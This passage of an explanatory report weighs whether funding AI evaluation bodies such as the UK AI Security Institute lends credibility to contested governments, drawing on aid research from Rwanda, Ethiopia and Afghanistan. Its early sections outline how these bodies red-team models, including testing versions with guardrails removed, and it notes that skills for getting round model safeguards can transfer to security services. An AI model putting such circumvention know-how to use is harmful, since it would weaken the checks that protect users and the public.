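# Whether funding public AI evaluation bodies lends credibility to contested governments or developers

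## What public AI evaluation bodies are and what it means to legitimise a government

Public AI evaluation bodies are government units that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Many are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. Taxpayers cover most of their costs, but foundations, companies and other states also give them money, staff, computing power and access to models. Some people object that this support lends credibility to a government whose conduct is in dispute, or to the companies whose models the bodies test.

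In a hypothetical case, a foundation that works on AI risk receives a request from the technology ministry of a country whose government has jailed opposition leaders. The foundation has publicly condemned the arrests. The ministry wants the foundation to pay eight engineers for three years to test whether new AI models can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power grid. Everyone at the foundation agrees that the tests would be useful, but they disagree about whether paying for them would also benefit the ministers, and how much that should count.

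### What the bodies do

Testing before release requires the developer's consent. Britain's arrangement is voluntary, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended it but declined to rule out a law. The US counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. This report calls it "the US centre" throughout. Its parent agency, NIST, says in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the centre's current mission includes making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors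 in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let the British and US bodies test their models before release.

Agreements vary in how much access they give testers. Under some, testers type questions as any customer would. Others go much further. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

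The body then decides what to test. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained that the institute picked models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affected users and society, whether they could act without human oversight, and whether their safeguards were weak. Staff try to begin from a risk model, a worked-out path from an ability of the system to actual harm, and to build tests that cover that path.

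UK AISI uses four main kinds of test. Automated question sets are cheap to run and cover many topics. A language model grades the answers, and staff check its grades against those of human experts. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, often to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get the model to give harmful help. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

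Because there is little time for testing before a release, the institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers. The first consists of light automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, a standard round follows, which includes some manual work and takes another week or two. If that round also raises concerns, or the model's abilities have increased sharply, the model goes through an elevated round. This involves full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

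Findings go to the developer first. OpenAI says that in July 2025 the US centre found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and that the company fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week and more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI has an interest in making this account look good, but AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also called the collaboration successful.

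The public sees only part of the results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts among those who receive findings. A New York Times story carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 reported that UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but keeps much of its research private. The US centre has stopped publishing its research and lacks a permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

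Test results from public evaluation bodies neither license nor ban an AI system. UK AISI, which has no regulatory power, wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for tests to certify a system as safe. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, the American body. It is less clear how much the testers know about the way companies build their models. The New York Times wrote that British researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but UK AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

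### Money and staff

Published budgets for UK AISI range from £66 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The institute's own figure is £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives £240 million as the institute's share of a multi-year settlement made in 2025. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the settlement covers three years of day-to-day spending and four of capital. The £240 million would be £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four, so the institute's £66 million falls within that range. The New York Times reported £360 million in government money without giving a period. All these figures predate October 2026, when HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026),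 also without giving a period.

The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. That explains why the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer put it at just over one-sixth. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

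The figures for most other bodies are older. Every row of the table below the first two draws on *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

| Body | Published money | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m a year, before the October 2026 increase | No |
| US centre | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years | No |
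| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set up | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |
| Canadian institute | C$50m over five years | No |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50m to set up, in 2022 | No |
| Japanese and French bodies | No clear figure | No |

UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, strategy and operations teams, while The New York Times put its total staff at roughly 100. NIST gives no headcount for the US centre, but Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people, which would mean the US centre has a few dozen. Pay limits hiring at both, which gives them good reason to welcome outside help. Below senior level, UK AISI offers up to £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

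### Forms of outside support

Help from outside the government's own budget comes in several forms:

- Cash grants, which pay for salaries, equipment or a whole team, as in the invented case.
- Co-funded research programmes, in which a government and outside donors pay into one pot. The Alignment Project, a British scheme for research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.
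- Seconded staff, whose usual employer lends them for a time. AI Security Institute job adverts provide for secondments, and NIST has offered guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits.
- Computing credits, meaning prepaid use of a company's machines or models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body from UK AISI.
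- Model access, above all to systems that the developer has not yet released.
- Joint tests, in which two governments' bodies examine the same model. UK AISI and the US centre did this with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and with the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

A government can replace a foundation's cash with its own, but it cannot replace a developer's permission to test an unreleased model or another government's name on a joint test. These forms of support also differ in visibility. Few people outside the organisations involved will hear of a secondment, while a joint test usually ends in a publication naming both governments.

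### State, regime, government and bureaucracy

The claim that a grant "legitimises the government" is ambiguous because "government" can mean several things. The state is the lasting legal entity, with a territory and a population, that signs treaties and owes debts. The regime is the set of rules, written or unwritten, that determines who gets power and how they may use it. The government of the day is the people who currently hold political office. The bureaucracy is the permanent offices and staff under them.

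Britain in July 2026 illustrates all four. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, so the government had changed. The regime, a parliamentary monarchy, stayed the same and supplied the rules for the handover. The state, the United Kingdom, kept its treaties and debts. The bureaucracy also carried on. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) showed the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, greeting the new prime minister, and UK AISI published research the same week. If soldiers had closed Parliament instead, the regime would have fallen too, but many of the same officials might have stayed in their jobs.

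The bureaucracy's independence had limits even here. Burnham's government broke up the science department that had housed UK AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A donor who had paid for a team in a science ministry would have found it working at the centre of government, close to the prime minister.

### Legitimacy, recognition and credibility

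A government is contested when people at home or abroad seriously dispute its right to rule or its conduct in office. Such a government can lack several things, and a grant affects each differently.

Normative legitimacy means actually having the right to rule, which a foundation can hardly confer. If that right comes from free elections or the consent of the governed, foreign funding for eight engineers does not supply it. Theories that base the right to rule on how well a state serves its people are a partial exception, since protection from dangerous technology is a service, but even on those theories a testing team would contribute very little to a government's legitimacy.

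A government has perceived legitimacy when citizens or others believe it has the right to rule. That belief can be false, and it can grow or shrink without any change in the government's actual right to rule. Most worries about grants concern perceived legitimacy.

Recognition is the formal act by which one state accepts a government as the representative of another country. Because only states can grant it, a joint test between two governments raises the question of whether one has recognised the other, while funding from a foundation or company does not.

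Credibility is narrower than legitimacy. It means that people believe and trust someone on a particular matter, such as the safety of a product. A company can gain it without claiming a right to rule, and a ministry can gain it even if most citizens would like to vote it out. OpenAI says that outside experts' analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", which is a claim about credibility.

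### Whose opinion might change

Perceived legitimacy and credibility depend on the audience, and there are at least five audiences. Citizens may think better of a government that appears to protect them. Officials may decide that a unit with foreign backing is worth joining or defending in a budget fight. Other governments may come to treat the country as a serious partner. Credibility may also affect whom AI companies trust with an unreleased model and where investors put their money.

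British statements address most of these audiences directly. The government's 2025 factsheet says the institute's findings give the public "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI. The Treasury said its October 2026 security package would give investors confidence to build in Britain, and called the two companies' model credits "a vote of confidence" in the country's leadership. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had lobbied for the extra money and expected it to bring Britain more "credibility on the global stage" (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). All three had an interest in making these claims, and none reported measuring whether anyone's opinion had changed. The statements do show that a government and the industry around it may value an evaluation body partly for the impression it makes.

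A grant can lend credibility with one audience and go unnoticed by another. In the invented case, most citizens would never hear of the eight engineers unless the minister held a launch, but an AI company deciding whether to share an unreleased model would study the team closely. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. The think tank calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that competence can win over developers regardless of what citizens think of the prime minister.

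### Three views of the grant

On the first view, the foundation should refuse, because strengthening a state's institutions strengthens the people who command them. A donor who holds this view can still use bypass funding, which means spending the money in the country through charities, universities or international bodies instead of its government. On the second view, the foundation may pay, because the engineers belong to a civil service that works for the public and will outlast the ministers. On the third view, it should judge this grant individually, weighing the good the tests would do, the conditions the ministry would accept, and the degree of complicity, meaning how far the money would contribute to a wrong that someone else commits.

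Part of the disagreement is moral. People who agree on every fact about the ministry may still disagree about how distant a contribution must be before it stops counting as complicity. Much of the rest is factual. If outside money does not raise a government's standing with its citizens, the case for refusal loses one of its main arguments. If ministers can direct what the testers examine and publish, the civil service defence is hard to sustain. Capture, in which a public body comes to serve those it oversees or depends on instead of the public, would also undermine that defence, whether by ministers, developers or donors. The dispute also depends on whether tests and donated credits make companies look safer than they are, whether joint tests give a government standing abroad, and whether a donor can enforce a grant's conditions after the money has been paid.

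## The case against funding: helping the state's machinery helps its rulers

People who would turn down the ministry's request object that the ministers would benefit from it, even if the eight engineers did good work. The argument comes from debates about foreign aid, and one of its bluntest versions concerns the health of children in Rwanda.

In 2015, *Boston Review* ran a debate on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give money where the evidence suggests it will do the most good. The philosopher Peter Singer defended the movement. The Princeton economist Angus Deaton replied that the experiments behind such giving measure a project's immediate effects but not its effects on politics. For example, he accused Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, of "farming" children by keeping more of them alive in exchange for foreign support for a government that Deaton called undemocratic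 and oppressive. He conceded that aid sometimes helps the people it should, but said it also gives dictators "the means to insulate themselves from the needs and wishes of their people".

Proof that the health care works does not answer this objection, because Deaton grants that it works and argues that it is what Kagame has to offer donors. The same would be true of AI testing. A competent team would give ministers something to show abroad and something to use at home, whereas an incompetent one would do little for them.

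Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, replied to Deaton in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (Dr. Agnes, 2015). She pointed to health insurance open to all Rwandans and a steep fall in maternal deaths, and asked whether Deaton thought the country would be more democratic if it neglected basic needs. She also accused him of assuming that Africans do not love their children, and called that racism. As a minister she had a stake in the matter, and she did not address whether foreign support made her government harder to challenge, though Deaton's short essay offered no evidence that it had. Her question about neglect is still fair, because refusing to help a government provide a service leaves somebody without it.

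Other writers have explained in more detail how aid might strengthen rulers. In *Do No Harm*, Anderson (1999) drew on the experience of aid workers in war zones and concluded that aid given during a conflict becomes part of it, however neutral the agency tries to be. Aid agencies then tried out her approach in twelve field programmes, and the resulting manual, *Options for Aid in Conflict* (Anderson, 2000), lists five ways aid can feed a conflict. Fighters can steal it, and it can go to one group and not another, shift wages and prices, free local resources for war, and legitimise some people and activities.

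Legitimisation and freed resources are the dangers that matter most for a testing team, because it doesn't hand out food that could be stolen or choose which villages get aid. Later work on authoritarian states adds the dangers that rulers will use new skills for repression and become less answerable to their citizens.

### Symbolic endorsement

*From Principle to Practice* (2017), published by Anderson's organisation, CDA Collaborative, defines legitimisation as an organisation using its resources, or appearing to use them, to support a governing authority. Because the appearance is enough, a donor can legitimise an authority without intending to. The authority may take credit for the project. Anderson found that it may also use its dealings with foreign staff to spread its message abroad, or to appear to serve local people when it does not.

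CDA Collaborative suggests asking whether the donor gives resources directly to the authority and whether the authority has a say in where and when they go. Both are true in the invented case, since the ministry would receive the money and run the team. CDA Collaborative adds that neither is bad in itself, and that an agency can also do damage by shunning a decent authority.

The closest parallel to AI testing is probably an economic ranking. *How Not to Engage with Authoritarian States* (Cheeseman and Desrosiers, 2023), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, describes how Georgia set out in the mid-2000s to climb an international index of the cost of doing business. With a few well-chosen reforms, it rose from 100th to among the best-rated countries. The government gained credibility abroad and more foreign investment, although none of the reforms improved the rule of law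 or access to justice. An AI testing team could likewise make a government look competent to foreign officials and investors without improving its courts.

The effect on citizens is likely to be much weaker, because most of them would never hear of the team. Field reports from aid workers cannot measure how many people's minds a project changed; survey experiments are better suited to that. The foundation has publicly condemned the arrests, so its name on the grant would help the ministers more than the name of a donor that had kept quiet. But it could keep condemning the arrests while funding the tests, which would make the grant harder to present as approval.

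### Skills that rulers can redirect

According to Cheeseman and Desrosiers, strengthening ministries, armed forces and agencies often helps authoritarian leaders keep political control. In Rwanda's decentralisation, one of their examples, the government and its donors moved services to local offices, and local administrators signed performance contracts. Services improved a good deal, but the ruling party also gained a firmer hold on each locality. The government insisted that citizens report local leaders' failings, which let national leaders discipline those officials and blame them when policies went wrong.

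Rule-of-law assistance raises the same worry. In *Norms, Legitimacy and Power*, Zajac Sannerholm and Bergquist examined such assistance from 2002 to 2011 to ten countries in Central Asia and North Africa, all of which international rankings classed as authoritarian or not free. They warn of the danger that "an authoritarian regime becomes a more effective authoritarian regime". Multilateral donors committed the most, $19.8 million, to transparency in public administration. But they also committed $14.1 million to customs and border security and $8.5 million to law enforcement, compared with $5.1 million for judicial reform and access to justice and only $185,000 for civil society and the media. These figures come from a database with gaps, and they record what donors promised to fund, not what the police later did.

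In 2012, lawyers for an Ethiopian farmer announced a plan to sue the British government, according to the Developmental Leadership Program's *International donors* (2015). The farmer alleged that a state programme had forced thousands of families, including his own, to resettle, and that soldiers tortured him when he tried to go home. His lawyers argued that Britain shared responsibility because its aid department had funded the programme. A donor that builds up an agency takes some risk over how others will use it, though whether paying for part of a programme makes the donor complicit in everything done under it is a separate question.

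Of the four mechanisms, this one applies most strongly to AI testing. To find out whether a model can break into a power grid, engineers build a practice network, give the model tools and adjust the set-up until the model performs as well as it can. A security service that wants to get into a dissident's phone needs many of the same skills. Engineers who learn to get round a model's safeguards for a test can also do so for an interior minister. A team that can compare models reliably could also advise the police on which is best at sorting intercepted messages, or the army on which to use for planning. Testers who find a weakness in a foreign company's product could also be tempted to pass the details to a domestic competitor.

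This argument is an inference from what testers do, and its strength depends on the kind of test and the country. Cyber tests have the most obvious second use. Tests of whether a model helps people grow a pathogen are of little use for surveillance, though a secret weapons programme could use them to find the most helpful models. Eight more engineers would add little to a government whose intelligence service already employs hundreds of hackers, but could make a large difference to one with hardly any.

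The ministers could reassign the engineers without breaking the grant agreement. After three years the engineers would be trained civil servants, and a government can normally move its civil servants where it likes. Britain's institute changed departments in 2026 for reasons unrelated to repression.

### Freed budget

A grant can also help a government by paying for something it would otherwise have bought itself. Economists call money fungible when its owner can move it freely between uses. Suppose the foundation pays the full cost of the eight engineers in the invented case, at $100,000 each per year, or $2.4 million over three years. The grant's effect depends on what the ministry would have done without it.

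| Engineers the ministry would have paid for anyway | Extra engineers the grant buys | Ministry money freed over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | $0 |
| 5 | 3 | $1.5 million |
| 8 | 0 | $2.4 million |

The grant frees either its own amount or what the ministry would have spent on the same work, whichever is smaller. In the middle row, the foundation believes it is paying for eight engineers but adds only three. The $1.5 million for the other five is in effect a gift to the government. If the government gives the police a tenth of any spare money, they receive $150,000. The more seriously the ministry takes AI testing, the more of the grant becomes general support for the government.

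Anderson describes this effect in war zones, where aid agencies that take over the care of civilians can free local resources for fighting. CDA Collaborative says authorities may gradually drop a service because they know aid agencies will take it over, and in extreme cases have used the savings for violence against the people they stopped serving. The gravest example is Rwanda before the 1994 genocide. According to the Developmental Leadership Program's summary of Peter Uvin's book *Aiding Violence*, donors kept supporting a government they thought was good at development, and their aid helped it acquire the weapons that killers later used.

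The same logic applies to AI testing, but the amounts are far smaller. In one area Anderson describes, a single aid agency provided 90 per cent of paid local jobs. In another, an agency estimated that militias had looted aid worth $400 million in one rampage. By comparison, the $1.5 million in the middle row comes to $500,000 a year, which is 0.0025 per cent of the budget of a government that spends $20 billion a year.

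Model access frees almost no government money, since no ministry could have bought it, but computing credits free whatever the ministry would have spent on computing. A donor can also require the government to contribute its own money. One agency in Anderson's manual feared that the health ministry would cut funding for a hospital the agency was supporting, so the agency made more government involvement a condition of its work, and the ministry appointed a full-time doctor.

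### Weaker accountability to citizens

A government that depends on taxpayers has some reason to listen to them. Cheeseman and Desrosiers report a line of research that likens aid to oil income, in that aid lets rulers spend without asking their citizens and shields them from blame when the state fails to deliver. They also note that donors often negotiate with the head of government and one or two ministries, then set the terms in a treaty, which leaves out the legislature and civil society.

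Maschhaupt, El Assal and Wandeto (2025), in *Can ODA enable autocratic entrenchment?*, compared three donor-backed programmes that make cash payments to poor families: a grant for older people in Uganda, the Productive Safety Net Programme in Ethiopia, and Takaful and Karama in Egypt. All three countries are electoral autocracies, which hold elections but restrict political competition. The researchers found that ruling regimes can use such payments to legitimise themselves, win over opposition groups or make up for unpopular reforms. Donors can make matters worse when they join in political favouritism, use their money as leverage and keep civil society out of the discussions.

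In *How international aid inadvertently props up autocratic regimes*, Maschhaupt and El Assal explain that Egypt secured a $12 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund in 2016, on condition that it replace food and fuel subsidies with payments to the poor. The World Bank supported the new scheme, which by its own figures reaches nearly four million families with about $18 a month each. An independent evaluation found small benefits. Maschhaupt and El Assal conclude that, while the government suppresses dissent, the payments mainly soften austerity and help to justify it.

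The study traces plausible ways that aid could help rulers stay in power, but it cannot show how much the aid mattered. It relies on existing analyses, reports and secondary data. It covers three chosen cases and does not compare them with similar governments that received no such aid, so it cannot establish whether the rulers would have been weaker without it. The researchers say only that the long-term political harm "could" outweigh the benefits to recipients. They also limit their criticism to programmes that governments run, because charities' programmes tend to sit outside state budgets and follow a different political logic.

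Little of this applies to AI testing. Maschhaupt and El Assal attribute the political power of cash payments to their scale, directness and visibility. A team of eight engineers testing chatbots for the technology ministry has none of these, so its work is very unlikely to stop people from protesting or change how they vote.

The argument that outside funding weakens oversight by the legislature is more plausible. Members of parliament have less reason to ask what the testers found, or who saw the results, if they did not vote the money. If the ministry also signs a confidential access agreement with a developer, a few officials, one foundation and one company could decide most of the team's work without anyone else in the country knowing. That would be a real loss of accountability, though a small one compared with those that aid researchers describe.

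### Why the ministry asks for this grant

Cheeseman and Desrosiers argue that the growing number of donors, including China and Russia, lets authoritarian governments pick the partnerships that demand the least threatening political reforms. Such governments present themselves as allies on an issue the donor cares about, knowing that work on it will not affect the structures that keep them in power. Rwanda steered donors early on towards infrastructure and information technology. Ethiopia preferred to meet donors one at a time, which gave it more control over the terms.

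The evidence for this argument is broad but indirect. The two political scientists surveyed more than 250 publications and added four case studies and their own earlier research. They picked the cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases cannot show how often it holds. Their headline figure is that autocracies' share of official aid rose from 64 per cent in 2010 to 79 per cent in 2019. That rise may overstate how far donors moved towards autocrats. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces part of the fall in aid to electoral democracies to countries that donors kept funding after they were reclassified as autocracies.

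AI testing looks like the sort of partnership such a government would choose, because it is technical and modern and does not involve elections, courts or prisoners. The ministry's enthusiasm is therefore not evidence that the government is opening up. It is not evidence of harm either, because a project can pose no threat to rulers without making them stronger.

The greater risk may be that the grant makes the foundation less willing to criticise the government. Cheeseman and Desrosiers write that by the 2010s many donors in Rwanda had learned to raise human rights only in vague terms, during meetings about other matters, because the government shamed those who criticised it. The foundation spoke out about the jailed opposition leaders before it had a team in the ministry to protect. Three years into the grant, with the engineers halfway through an important test, its staff might find good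 reasons to delay the next statement.

### Whether the argument leads to refusal

Several writers who describe these mechanisms do not conclude that donors should stay away. Anderson points out that giving no aid also has effects, often bad ones. Cheeseman and Desrosiers reject disengagement outright. They argue that leaving closes off chances for reform, destroys personal contacts that are hard to rebuild, and makes room for authoritarian donors. They recommend that donors assess in advance how each major programme might strengthen authoritarian rule.

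The statistical research they summarise is also evidence against the idea that helping the state always helps its rulers. In one review of 64 studies of development aid, 39 found a modest positive effect on democracy and 30 a negative one, so some must have found both. Other work they cite suggests that aid amplifies existing trends, helping democracy in countries moving towards it and harming it in countries moving away. This makes the country's direction at least as important to the foundation as its present state, and recent arrests of opposition leaders are a bad sign.

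Only some of the arguments against leaving apply to a foundation. States cannot easily cut ties with countries they trade with and need for action on climate change or crime, but a private donor can decline to make a grant without ending any other relationship. The worry about who would fill the gap applies to both. If the foundation declines, an AI company might offer to pay for the engineers who will test its products.

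An article in The Conversation argues for a stricter rule than a general policy of engagement. Aid to authoritarian states is acceptable only when it moves them towards democracy or helps people in desperate need, and only under tight conditions and regular review. AI testing fits neither ground well. It does nothing for elections or the rule of law. Work to prevent an epidemic comes closer to humanitarian aid, but that exception covers money given to help people in need "rather than to strengthen the government", and a grant to the ministry's own team would probably do some of both.

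In December 2020, Cheeseman wrote that donors were increasingly willing to fund authoritarian governments in Africa because they delivered development, and he called for more support for democracy. A reply from January 2021, republished by The Elephant, disputes his figures for Ethiopia. Total aid rose to $4.93 billion in 2018, but aid from the main Western donor countries fell that year from $2.26 billion to $2.06 billion. The whole increase came from the World Bank, which had tied the money to opening up the economy. The reply is right about who was paying and why, but it does not settle whether the money strengthened the government, because a ruler can benefit from a World Bank loan as easily as from a British grant.

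The critics' larger complaint is that political conditions on aid let outsiders dictate reforms and take decisions away from a country's own institutions, and that African civil society groups that take foreign money come to answer to donors instead of citizens. This complicates the case for refusing to fund the ministry and using bypass funding to pay a local university or charity. Cheeseman and Desrosiers also doubt that route, because authoritarian governments often co-opt such groups or found their own, and by one estimate between 110 and 120 regimes restrict civil society in some way. Funding a university team would at least keep the foundation's money out of the ministry's budget. But the team would find it harder to persuade a developer to share an unreleased model, and the ministry could still hire away the team's best people.

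Deaton instead told students who wanted to help to go to Washington or London, work against the harm that rich countries do, such as the arms trade, and support more funding for research on tropical disease. A foundation that followed his example could pay for AI tests in its own country and publish the methods. A contested government's ministers would then have no foreign grant to announce and would save nothing on salaries, although their security service could still read the methods.

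## The case for funding: the civil service is not the government

People who would pay for the eight engineers can share the critics' low opinion of the ministers. They argue that funding a ministry need not help the politicians who run it, because government offices usually outlast the people in charge of them and citizens need the offices' work whoever is in charge. They add that the staff follow professional norms, such as those of medicine or engineering, that ministers did not write.

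The fourth step does not follow from the other three. An army can be durable, necessary and professional, yet few people would say that paying its wages does nothing for the president who commands it. The argument depends on how far ministers can direct a particular office and what they gain from it. The hardest recent test came in Afghanistan in August 2021. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had fought the US-backed government for twenty years, took over a state that foreign donors largely paid for.

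### Why donors stopped paying Afghan ministries

Foreign grants had covered about 75 per cent of Afghan public spending, according to *Beyond Emergency Relief* (2021), a report by the conflict-prevention organisation International Crisis Group. Donors cut off everything except emergency aid as soon as Kabul fell to the Taliban. For years they had warned the Taliban that taking power by force would leave them poor and isolated, and funding them afterwards might have encouraged insurgents elsewhere. Donors also expected voters to object to headlines about aid propping up the new regime.

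The law also made it hard to fund Afghan ministries. Sanctions already covered the Taliban and many of their leaders, and it was unclear whether they now applied to the ministries those leaders ran. The World Bank usually insists on dealing with a recognised state, and the International Monetary Fund said it had to pause its assistance because Afghanistan lacked a recognised government. A UN consultant said that Washington would not let multilateral funds pay any Afghan civil servant, "not even a school janitor".

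One Western official estimated that about 380,000 civilian employees were still on the Afghan state's books, many of them unpaid for months. The new Taliban head of one office found that half the staff had left the country and he had no budget. Two thirds of health facilities lost their funding when the World Bank withdrew from a large support programme. Humanitarian agencies found stopgap money for doctors and nurses, but clinics also needed electricity. Afghanistan imported most of its grid power, and donors had been paying $280 million a year for it.

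It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the decision to stop paying ministries. International Crisis Group blamed the aid cut-off above all, but the United States had also frozen the central bank's reserves, banks abroad were refusing Afghan business, and there was a drought. A senior US Treasury official blamed the climate and Taliban mismanagement. Crisis Group's worst forecast, of hundreds of thousands of deaths over the winter, also looks too high in hindsight, and *After the Aid Axe* (2025), its later report, accepts that warnings of mass starvation may have been exaggerated. Emergency aid, which peaked at $3.8 billion in 2022, helped prevent famine. Even so, the economy shrank by a fifth, and more than half of Afghans faced acute food insecurity within months.

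### Paying officials without recognising their ministers

In December 2021 the International Crisis Group urged donors to work with the Afghan state, which they had just abandoned. Many middle-ranking officials were still at their posts and could resume work quickly if someone paid them. Crisis Group wanted the World Bank to release about $1.5 billion in unspent Afghan funds for health, schools, food and rural livelihoods, working through ministries where necessary. The Bank's earlier work with non-state groups in El Salvador and Yemen provided precedents for doing this without a recognised government. Crisis Group admitted that the plan had a political drawback, because it meant tacitly accepting that people on terrorism lists controlled some of the ministries.

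Donors mostly declined and paid charities and UN agencies instead. By 2023 these had become what Suhrke and Schmeidl (2023), in *Working with the Taliban*, call a parallel state for basic services. The argument continued, and in *Principled pragmatism is required*, Bowden (2026) proposed separating three kinds of engagement. Humanitarian engagement secures access for aid workers and delivers life-saving help. Service delivery, or technical engagement, means working with the departments that run health, education and agriculture. Political engagement concerns legitimacy and recognition, and he would leave it to diplomats, provided it does not delay the other two.

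Mark Bowden, who used to coordinate the UN's humanitarian and development work in Afghanistan, negotiated with the Taliban from 2012. He says those talks were about access and keeping clinics and schools open, never about political legitimacy. When local Taliban threatened to tax cash assistance, the movement's political commission ruled it exempt and enforced the ruling. Bowden has a stake in showing that his negotiations worked, but when asked whether outsiders can engage without legitimising, he concedes "not really". He argues that states already accept this drawback with many other governments whose records trouble them, and that refusing to engage takes resources and oversight away from Afghans while leaving the Taliban in charge.

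This weaker claim, that rulers gain something from technical help but citizens gain more, is easier to defend than the one this section began with.

In Bowden's terms, paying for AI testers would be technical, and a signing ceremony with the minister would be political. A foundation can stay away from such a ceremony, but it cannot stop the minister from holding one.

Scott R. Anderson, a former US State Department lawyer, offers a legal version of the same idea in a chapter of Mathiesen and Vestenskov's *Still Here* (2024). When a state's official authorities are absent and somebody has to do their job, international law sometimes treats the people who do it as acting for the state. He suggests that other states accept the Taliban in this role for one function at a time. For example, health officials might draw on Afghan accounts abroad to buy medicine without gaining any claim to the country's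 UN seat. Foreign governments would agree which functions qualified, adjust their sanctions, and reconsider if the Taliban abused the arrangement. He concedes that even this might strengthen the Taliban's hold on power.

He would decide which functions are essential by asking whether the last recognised government performed them, whether other governments generally do, and whether international best practice or the country's legal obligations call for them. AI testing would do badly on the first two criteria, because governments only began setting up testing bodies in 2023. It might still qualify as public safety, which is among the domestic functions he expects the rule to cover.

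### How the four steps fare

Afghanistan's civilian ministries kept many of their staff, but its security forces, which had several hundred thousand people at least on paper, disappeared within weeks. A donor also can't be sure whom a lasting office will serve. Foreigners spent two decades building up ministries for one Afghan government, and the Taliban inherited what was left. The engineers in the invented case might later work for better or worse ministers than the present ones. Their team of eight may also not last, since a single AI company could hire all of them.

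The claim that citizens depend on public offices whoever rules has the most evidence. Suhrke and Schmeidl reviewed the Taliban's first period in power, from 1996 to 2001, when several agencies suspended work over the treatment of women and girls. UNICEF stopped supporting schools in Herat until girls could attend. Oxfam halted repairs to Kabul's water system for nearly three years. None of these suspensions changed Taliban policy, and the agencies eventually resumed work on compromise terms. Critics inside Oxfam estimated that halting the repairs had put 1,800 people at risk of death from unsafe water.

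AI testing has no such queue. It is more like disease surveillance, which Bowden lists among the tasks that need contact with Afghan officials, and which few people miss until there is an outbreak. Refusing to fund AI tests would therefore do citizens much less visible harm than closing a clinic, so the foundation is under less moral pressure to fund them.

Professional norms were the weakest safeguard. The Taliban barred women from the civil service and from work with charities, as CSIS's *The Future of Assistance for Afghanistan* (2024) describes, and teachers' and doctors' codes of practice did not prevent it. Interference varied by subject. Bowden finds more room for compromise in health and agriculture than in education, and International Crisis Group reported in 2025 that Taliban officials reject foreign advice on social policy but are much more open to international standards for running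 an economy. AI testing would probably face less interference at first, though that could change once a result embarrassed a minister or interested the intelligence service. The US centre is an early test of how much independence AI testers can keep.

Helping a government office may also help its rulers. International Crisis Group now says openly that supporting the Afghan economy enlarges the Taliban's tax base and so strengthens the regime. But aid that bypassed the ministries helped the Taliban as well. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that large-scale humanitarian aid let the Taliban leave the care of their population to UN agencies. The UN also flew in dollars to pay for its work, and private banks used many of those dollars to buy local currency from the Taliban-run central bank. American auditors found that the Taliban had siphoned off some of the aid.

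So the Taliban gained either way, but the Afghan case doesn't show which route gave them more, because donors never paid the ministries enough to allow a comparison. The case does suggest that even a grant to a university could benefit ministers, for instance if it paid for tests they would otherwise have funded.

### What the law counts as recognition

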